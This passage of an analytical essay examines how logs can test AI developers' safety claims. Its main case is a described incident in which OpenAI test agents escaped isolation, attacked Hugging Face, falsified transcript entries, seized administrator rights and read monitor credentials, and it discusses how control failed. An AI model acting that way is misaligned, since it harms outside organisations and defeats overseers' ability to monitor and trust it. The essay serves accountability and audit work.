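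The investigators repeated the test on the larger set, with a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six others, but couldn't trace one. They concluded that they held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though with a sample that small the true figure could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. Some transcripts ended too early, and others had lost entries when an agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state. METR estimated separately that resets had removed 3–4% of the activity from the records, but OpenAI redacted part of the method, so readers can't check that estimate.

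The investigators learned that agents had falsified some entries, and pieced together who had organised the main projects, only on the third visit, when they had the larger set. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. If the investigation had ended after that visit, the published account would have been based on less than a third of the activity.

The test can't reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because both the search for transcripts and the sample of messages started from the board. Agents also communicated in other places, but OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the same server, and METR's scans suggest that little of the relevant communication took place elsewhere.

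A count of the board's contents needs to define what it counts. The copy that METR analysed contained about 1.2 million entries, but agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling them, the investigators counted a little over 70,000 messages and files, about one-seventeenth of the number of entries.

### Putting times on the actions

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't add them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example from a web server's reply, and estimated the times of the actions in between from the number of steps.

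They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. These tests make the method look somewhat better than it is, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are weakest in long stretches without any.

OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The ten times that the investigators had found in the transcript were correct to within a few seconds, and the ten they had estimated were correct to within a few minutes.

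The estimates are accurate enough to put the main events in order, but not to enforce a ten-minute limit. They are also less reliable near the end of a transcript, where an auditor would look to find out when a run stopped.

### Records that the agents could have changed

METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. It judged the falsified entries it found to be minor, but could not rule out having missed others.

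OpenAI says, more reassuringly, that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts could be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read. But METR guesses that a grader would have used transcripts like the ones it read, in which case the accounts conflict. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it. An auditor could settle this by asking which system writes each record and comparing both records of the same run.

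The board has a different weakness, which is that agents could have edited or deleted old messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator rights on the server a week earlier, on 13 July, and control of much more of the surrounding infrastructure on 19 July. The investigators found attempts to alter old messages before the end of 13 July but no successful ones, and they thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the board. However, they had no transcripts from the following six days, when the agents had the most power to alter it.

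If another party had held hourly checkpoints of the server's storage, the investigators could have checked whether the messages from 8 to 13 July had changed by 20 July.

### AI agents as readers of the logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were a million tokens long, reading them would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

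The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents went through every transcript twelve times, looking for one kind of behaviour each time, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves but often had to trust the agents' conclusions.

They report that one agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an action against Hugging Face was malicious and deceptive. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

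The search for the 15 authors gives a rough idea of how much an AI reader can miss. The first search, by an AI agent, found three of them, and OpenAI's more careful search of the same transcripts found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise error rate, but the result fits what Dai and colleagues found about AI readers.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice because it wasn't independent, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have detected a lie. Future investigators could have another developer's model repeat the most important sweeps. They could also plant known entries in a copy of the transcripts and count how many the readers find.

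These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. When an AI reader reports that an agent attacked Hugging Face, a person can check the transcript. METR also reports that no agent in its sweep warned a human about what was happening, although a few briefly considered it. That finding is true only if the AI readers missed no warning in 1,300 transcripts, which nobody can confirm by reading a few passages.

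METR says that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face also relied on AI, using models that anyone can download, notably GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the attackers' encrypted material.

### Three accounts of the same attack

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
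|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The attackers' logs from an outside machine, matched to Hugging Face's own platform logs | OpenAI's transcripts, server records and security alerts | Transcripts and a copy of the board, both from OpenAI |
| Period | 9–13 July | 20 April–29 July | 26 June–13 July, nearly all from 7 July onwards |
| Strongest on | What reached Hugging Face | Early warnings and the response | What the agents did and how they reasoned |
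| Weakest on | Events inside OpenAI | Anything unfavourable that OpenAI missed or left out | Whether the safeguards and the response worked |

According to Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by Schneier, the company recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July. The accounts are consistent, because Hugging Face also counts an earlier stage in which the agents went through other organisations' systems. But a developer that had to choose one of these dates as the start of the attack window could choose the later one and make the attack appear two days shorter without writing anything false.

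OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree by seven hours about when the main message board began. OpenAI's timeline puts the board's first entry at 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates the board to about 23:00. METR reports that an agent had been writing test entries there for about seven hours before it posted a message meant for others, which probably explains the difference.

METR and OpenAI give closely matching times for the main steps of the attack. METR puts the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI puts it at 09:41. METR puts the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's machines at about 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 16:07. This agreement is good evidence that METR's reconstructed times are sound, but much weaker evidence that the events happened as described, because both accounts draw on OpenAI's records.

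Only OpenAI's account covers the early warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responding staff traced it to ExploitGym and found agents using a server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

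OpenAI therefore had a record of the board ten days before it restarted its tests, but the leaders of the July response either did not receive that record or did not take note of it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

METR couldn't check any of this. The May warning came before the period its review covered. The June alert fell within that period, but METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the review's scope. To judge the 27 June decision to let the test continue, an outsider would need the alert, the names and roles of those who saw it, and their reasons for the decision.

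OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An outsider could test this by running the monitor on the old transcripts. But OpenAI built the current system after studying this attack, so passing that test would not show how well it detects other attacks.

### Whether the safeguards held

OpenAI hasn't claimed that its safeguards held in July, so applying the method means writing a claim on its behalf. The claim would be that, from 7 to 13 July, the control system either prevented ExploitGym agents from acting on outside systems without authorisation or detected and stopped each attempt within a stated time. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, but not the isolation.

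The records contradict this claim. Agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July, and the last action in Hugging Face's timeline came 46 hours later. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the intrusion. OpenAI's alert came almost six days after that last action. OpenAI never published a time limit for stopping attempts, but the claim would be false under any limit because its control system did not stop the attack.

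At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. OpenAI's record of scheduled runs should show what happened. Even if a safeguard was responsible, it didn't stop all the agents, since others continued until the next day.

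The victim's records matter because a transcript alone can prove only that an agent sent a command and received a reply. Neither the agents nor OpenAI controlled Hugging Face's platform logs, which recorded effects on Hugging Face's own machines. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

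Many of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face counted come from logs the attackers left behind, which are less reliable than its own. The total also includes only the actions it could recover. Neither problem affects the verdict, because a single confirmed action is enough to contradict the claim. OpenAI's admission, which goes against its own interest, also supports the verdict.

The full extent of the damage is harder to establish. For example, OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, but METR had agreed not to examine how far the compromise spread. Outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's statement without a complete record of what the agents opened inside the company.

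### Whether OpenAI stood down

The evidence on standing down is much more uneven:

| Claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July | Hugging Face's account and the transcripts METR read | Corroborated |
| OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted access to it | OpenAI's statement to METR | Rests on OpenAI's word |
| The agents' activity inside OpenAI ended | OpenAI's technical report | Outside METR's scope |
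| Someone with authority lifted or renewed each emergency measure | No public record of the individual decisions | Undecidable |

The first finding is the strongest because two separate records support it. Hugging Face says it cut off access on 13 July, and METR found agents discovering that day that their credentials no longer worked. This doesn't prove that every agent had lost every route in, because METR's set of transcripts was incomplete and ended the same day.

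METR never used the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR's lack of access doesn't confirm this, because METR would also have had no access if OpenAI had refused it and left the model running elsewhere.

The activity inside OpenAI continued after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. An auditor could check these figures against a complete list of accounts created since the agents first gained administrator rights on 26 June, but nobody outside OpenAI has published such a check.

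OpenAI says its internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the investigation and the repairs. This is better than leaving the decision to the response team. But OpenAI hasn't published a decision for each measure, so outsiders can't determine whether the overall claim that it stood down is true.

### The dispute over the terms

The Indian Express wrote that the watchdogs were "kept on a short leash". The terms are open to criticism because the company under investigation chose the period, agreed to only some of the questions, selected the data and could remove passages from the result. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone as well as making corrections.

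METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected the investigators' judgement as they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

METR says that it stands by its substantive claims and that OpenAI was very forthcoming. OpenAI gave outsiders access during its own investigation, answered their questions and invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out.

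The record of the drafts supports METR on this point, since OpenAI supplied four times as many transcripts after the investigators wrote that the first set was inadequate. The investigators also published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, such as the falsified entries. The concessions probably did little damage to the seven answers. The more serious problem was that outsiders were not allowed to answer other questions, including why the staff let the test continue on 27 June, and candour about the agents' behaviour could not make up for that.

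### How Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found their incidents

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old transcripts. It started on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs had led to unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and four of the six involved the same organisation.

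The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Hugging Face's records had exposed OpenAI's agents, but Anthropic had no report from a victim to prompt its search or to check the result against. If Anthropic missed a seventh run, the organisation it affected may well have missed it too. Irregular, the company that hosted the tests, is conducting its own investigation, which could provide a second count of the runs.

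The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its incident in its network records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. Cyber Daily reports that the institute opened an investigation within an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

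AISI responded quickly once it noticed the activity, but its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, dates the start to 25 July, three days earlier. According to the paper, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm. The paper's 122 runs cover two challenges, but AISI's blog post mentions only one, so an auditor would first have to establish which tests the count includes.

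Anthropic's search was easier in one respect, because its test environments should have been closed and any sign of internet access was therefore suspicious. AISI deliberately gives models open internet access, according to its *Incident Report*, so its staff had to tell forbidden connections from permitted ones. However, they had only 122 runs to check and could examine each one far more closely than Anthropic could examine each of its 141,006.

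## How logs hold developers to their safety claims

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's security staff had an alert about the agents' message board, and ten days later the company restarted ExploitGym anyway. A log entry has consequences only if someone is required to act on it. A developer can create that obligation itself by making its approvals depend on the records. Legislators and courts can also impose it.

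### One claim and the logs beneath it

A safety case argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a long history in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The writer of a safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a particular piece of evidence to support or defeat it.

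Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop unauthorised network access from the research cluster, where "stop" means that they block an attempt, or detect it and end it within ten minutes. The claim might rest on these sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Log that could support it | Entry that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every route out of the cluster passes the network gateway | Tests that try other routes; the network provider's record of connections | A connection in the provider's record that the gateway never logged |
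| The gateway refuses every connection without a permission | The gateway's decisions, matched to the permission server's log | An allowed connection with no matching permission |
| The monitor checks every run and raises an alert for unauthorised access | The monitor's status entries, and its alerts for planted test cases | A planted case with no alert |
| Someone ends an offending run within ten minutes | The alerting system's log and the scheduler's log | An attempt that began at 14:07 in a run that ended at 14:31 |
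| Every exception has an approval and an end | Waivers and permissions, with their closing records | A filter still off after its waiver expired |
| The logs are intact and complete | Checkpoints held outside; comparison with an independent record | An action that only the independent record contains |

The main claim can still hold if some of these sub-claims fail. If the gateway lets a connection through, the developer can still say that its safeguards stopped the attempt, provided the monitor detected it and someone ended the run in time. A gap in the logs is more serious because it removes the evidence for every other sub-claim during the period it covers.

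The combined protection of two safeguards is easy to overestimate, because they may not fail independently. Suppose the gateway misses one forbidden connection in 100, and the monitor misses one in 20 of those. If the failures are independent, one in 2,000 gets past both. But if whoever gets past the gateway can also silence the monitor, the rate is one in 100, twenty times higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in July, agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. The safety case therefore needs a log of every use of the monitor's credentials, kept on a machine that those credentials can't access.

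The incident of 20 September is a good test of such a case. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a configuration error let a model reach the live internet, that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The first sub-claim failed because the model had a way out. The monitor worked, but as many as 18 minutes may have passed before a person began the review. In that case, the safeguards would have met a ten-minute limit only if something had ended the access before anyone looked. The published figures all come from OpenAI and don't include when the access ended.

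### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Eight days after that incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The company says it is working towards full safety cases. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

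OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts in write-once storage, monitoring runs in real time, and having urgent alerts both page a member of staff and pause the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

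An automatic pause is the most direct consequence a log entry can have. But an acknowledgement rule wouldn't have changed much on 27 June, because staff saw that alert and judged that the test could continue. OpenAI's proposal for approvals is more relevant to that kind of mistake. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. In their performance reviews, the managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and any incident response. If the safety case had included the June alert, those managers would have had to explain why it didn't matter.

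thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto. His most useful objection for record-keeping is that an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. Otherwise, a developer could log hundreds of blocked attempts to leave the sandbox without ever having to escalate one.

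The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the models a company's own staff use at work. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage, and monitored every internal deployment that uses tools. It also said that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so an outsider would need the decision records to find out which ones the company reviewed with the group.

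### An auditor inside the company

The people who write a safety case usually want the run to go ahead. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose giving the job of checking to a separate team that reports directly to the board. Listed companies and banks already have such teams. The proposal distinguishes three levels of audit:

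- *Model-level* audits examine what a model can do and whether tests of it are valid.
- *System-level* audits examine the controls around it, including access, logging, monitoring and incident response.
- *Governance-level* audits examine who decides, who can override a control, and whether warnings reach the right people.

Checking the claim about network access mostly requires the system-level audit. An internal auditor could plant a forbidden connection, see whether the gateway and monitor logged it, and time the response. Gomez and colleagues expect these audits to cost less than model-level ones, because ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills. The audit findings should also stay valid longer, since logging systems change more slowly than models.

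Governance audits are even cheaper but can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and incident procedures but left a known vulnerability unpatched. At OpenAI in June, the tool worked but the staff let the test continue, so an auditor would have needed both the technical log and the record of the staff's decision.

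Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The chief auditor can read material the company would never send outside, and the specialists make it harder to accuse the company of assessing its own work. Gomez and colleagues also want safeguards, such as a cooling-off period, before staff audit controls they recently helped design.

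Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three of them. They suggest reviewing the riskiest areas more often after an incident and conducting rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Software can also check some logs continuously. An hourly query for expired waivers would take little compute, and it would have caught a forgotten filter in the March example on the first morning.

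The proposal is an analysis of options and has not been tested in a trial. An internal auditor reports to the board, so the public learns the findings only if the board decides to publish them. Because the auditor works for the company, the findings won't satisfy anyone who distrusts the company as a whole. The proposal's main value is that the auditor can demand the May warning, the June alert and the restart decision together, without negotiating over scope.

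### What the law requires

None of the main legal duties requires a developer to keep the full set of control logs for a research cluster.

| Rule and start date | Records to keep | What to report or hand over | Models used only inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73, on high-risk systems; logging duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Serious incidents, generally within 15 days | Not while the developer is only researching or testing them |
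| EU AI Act, Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models; since 2 August 2025 | Documentation of serious incidents; the code of practice sets at least five years | Serious incidents, without undue delay; under the code, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Not if the model never reaches the EU market |
| California, SB 53; since 1 January 2026 | Full versions of any published documents that the developer redacted, for five years | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
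| New York, RAISE Act; from 1 January 2027 | Largely follows SB 53 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Largely follows SB 53 |

The European rules on high-risk systems are the most explicit about logs. They apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to AI in certain regulated products. Both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must retain the logs they control, and Article 21 lets an authority demand the supplier's logs with a reasoned request. Zhao gives the starting dates after the 2026 amendments, which are earlier for listed uses than for regulated products. He also notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

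AI developers could usefully adopt a rule from Article 73 for every serious incident. A supplier must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. OpenAI's July rebuild, which cleared the agents' message board, was a change of this kind.

For general-purpose models, the gap concerns models still in the laboratory. As The Next Web points out, the reporting duty in Article 55 starts when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI says that an internal research model carried out most of the July attack. Companies can voluntarily sign the code of practice to show that they comply. According to Gomez and colleagues, its commitment on internal checking requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its most serious risks properly. Signatories may choose who does that work,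 and a company could meet the commitment without showing a log to an outsider.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. OpenAI (2026) published its framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May. It applies to released models and, "in some cases", to internal ones that might circumvent oversight.

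But California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from the July attack. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls also counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That might cover the agents that falsified entries, but lawyers could dispute every part of that definition. Both sides would rely mainly on the transcripts and the written purpose of the test.

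Regulators also need logs to enforce reporting deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that one has occurred. To decide whether OpenAI knew enough to report after the May warning, after the June alert or only on 20 July, a regulator would need a log of who read each alert and what they concluded. Without such a record, a company can more easily claim that the reporting period began later.

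SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This provision comes closest to penalizing a developer for falsely announcing that safeguards held. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An external auditor would add to the laws above, which mostly rely on the developer's own reports. But the accord is nonbinding, so a company could drop the auditor without breaking any law.

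On 16 September, OpenAI made a further promise on its own. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose incidents, and came with six reports on behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. Outsiders can check the six reports, but because OpenAI decides which incidents qualify, they would need the full list of incidents to judge the selection.

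If a company tells the public that it follows a voluntary framework and its logs show that it doesn't, a state can sue it for misleading people, even though the framework isn't legally binding. The old logs then become evidence of whether the statement was true when the company made it.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI had chosen a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and wants the court to order it to stop and to pay damages.

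California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, an NPR report published by KPBS. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

No court has tested these allegations. "Lost control" could mean that an agent reached one forbidden website for a few seconds or that hundreds of agents attacked another company for days. The total also depends on whether each run, agent or attack counts as one incident. The gap between 80 incidents and six published reports may reflect different definitions, and OpenAI has disclosed some incidents elsewhere. A judge or an outside auditor would need the list itself, with each incident's date, affected system and stopping time.

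Each part of the state's case needs different records:

- To show that the attack was foreseeable, the state needs the May warning and the June alert, with the names of those who read them.
- To show that OpenAI misled the public, it needs the company's statements and what its records showed at the time.
- To show a danger to the public, it needs logs of what reached outside systems, preferably from the owners of those systems.

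Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in September and says OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents. According to KPBS, the state also accuses the company of stonewalling and of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office to share information and would continue to do so.

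Both statements could be true, since a company can hand over thousands of pages and leave the important questions unanswered. The subpoena and the replies to it would show which questions are open. States other than California are asking too. By late August, fifteen states had told OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama had sent its own subpoena, The Next Web reports. Florida's attorney general later asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails approved by a third party, according to thezvi. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

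Employees can also tell an investigator which records to ask for. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI dismissed them abruptly and that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. Wang co-led the company's safety-case programme, and Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the July attack. The letter gives only their side. But if their former colleagues are afraid to raise concerns, that also threatens the safety cases, because OpenAI's guidelines ask staff to put their objections to a training run in writing.

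### Whether detailed logs punish honest developers

A company lawyer could conclude from the suit that it might be safest to keep short logs, delete them quickly and discuss problems by phone. OpenAI investigated and counted its incidents and, according to the state, told the attorney general, who put the number in a complaint. A rival that never counted would have had no number to give. Written objections to a training run are even more dangerous in court, because they show that somebody warned the company.

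The suit also contains evidence against that lesson. OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, KPBS reports, and the state accuses it of testing without proper oversight. Keeping fewer records would have strengthened this accusation, and it wouldn't have hidden the attack, because Hugging Face had its own logs.

Other companies may not be as likely to be caught. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached after its own incidents had noticed anything. Suppose that a proven breach costs a developer an amount *L*, that full logs would prove it, and that without logs it comes to light only if an outsider notices, with probability *q*. Even if a court always assumes the worst about a developer without logs, the expected costs are:

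> with logs: *L*  without logs: *q* × *L*

The second is smaller unless outsiders notice every breach. With invented figures of $100 million for *L* and one in four for *q*, the developer saves an expected $75 million by not recording. This calculation leaves out the main reason to keep logs, which is to help staff stop an attack. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July recordings through its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. If an early alert cut the cost of a breach from $100 million to $20 million, the developer would lose less with logs than the $25 million it would expect to lose without them, even with no penalty for missing records. Logs can also clear a wrongly accused developer.

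So the objection is strongest for records that help outsiders but do little for the developer's own security, such as records of old decisions, written dissents and copies held by another party. There are three main proposals for protecting these records.

For decades, American environmental regulators have reduced penalties for companies that promptly disclose violations. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that discloses a violation within 21 days of finding it and corrects it can avoid most or all of the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness. The company must come forward before the government or a third party would probably have found the problem. OpenAI might not have qualified under a similar rule in July, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and found the name of OpenAI's server.

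Legal protection that is too broad would let a developer admit all its failures and still keep the evidence out of court. American patient safety law makes a sensible distinction. Hospitals can report mistakes to a specialist organisation for analysis, and courts generally can't use that analysis against them, but the patient's original medical record has no such protection. An equivalent rule for AI would protect an internal review or a written dissent in some cases, but never the gate's log or the decision to restart. Hugging Face and other victims should also keep their right to sue.

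*A duty to record* deals with the problem most directly, because a missing log becomes a violation whether or not anyone finds a breach. But the penalty has to be large enough. With the figures above, and leaving out the security benefits, an inspector who detects a missing log half the time would need the power to fine the developer at least $150 million. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, would hardly affect that calculation. Regulators could instead make the records a condition of continuing to train, as OpenAI's guidelines suggest. A delay of a few weeks may cost a frontier developer more than any fine in the current laws.

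Requiring developers to keep logs can conflict with offering them leniency for disclosing violations. The environmental policy denies leniency for violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. If AI law copied that exclusion and also required complete logs, almost nothing a developer found in them would qualify. To avoid this, legislators would have to offer leniency for prompt reporting even when the violation was found in a compulsory log.

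Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants to go further and make companies publish their agents' traces, including what engineers asked for. That would remove the developer's control over what outsiders see. It would also expose personal data and vulnerabilities, so requiring companies to keep the traces and show them to an investigator seems better.

American federal courts already allow an inference against a company that destroys data to deprive its opponent of it. Under section 412 of California's Evidence Code, courts should view evidence with distrust if the party offering it could have produced something stronger.

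These rules discourage a developer from deleting a bad log, but they do much less about a log it never created. A company can't produce stronger evidence that doesn't exist, and it has no general duty to preserve what it never recorded. An inference therefore works best alongside a duty to record, which establishes that the log should exist. Outside checkpoints would also help because they can prove that a log existed and roughly how long it was.

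The inference should also be proportionate to the loss. In Zhao's email case, it would be reasonable to resolve doubts against the firm for emails sent during the hour whose permission records it lost, but unreasonable to presume that it broke its policy all month. A developer that reports an outage when it happens, before anyone knows which records will matter, deserves more trust than one that first mentions it after a subpoena.

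Auditors shouldn't copy how courts handle missing evidence. The law needs a way to decide who loses because a judge has to rule for one side, but an auditor can answer "undecidable" and leave the court to decide what the developer should pay for losing the log.
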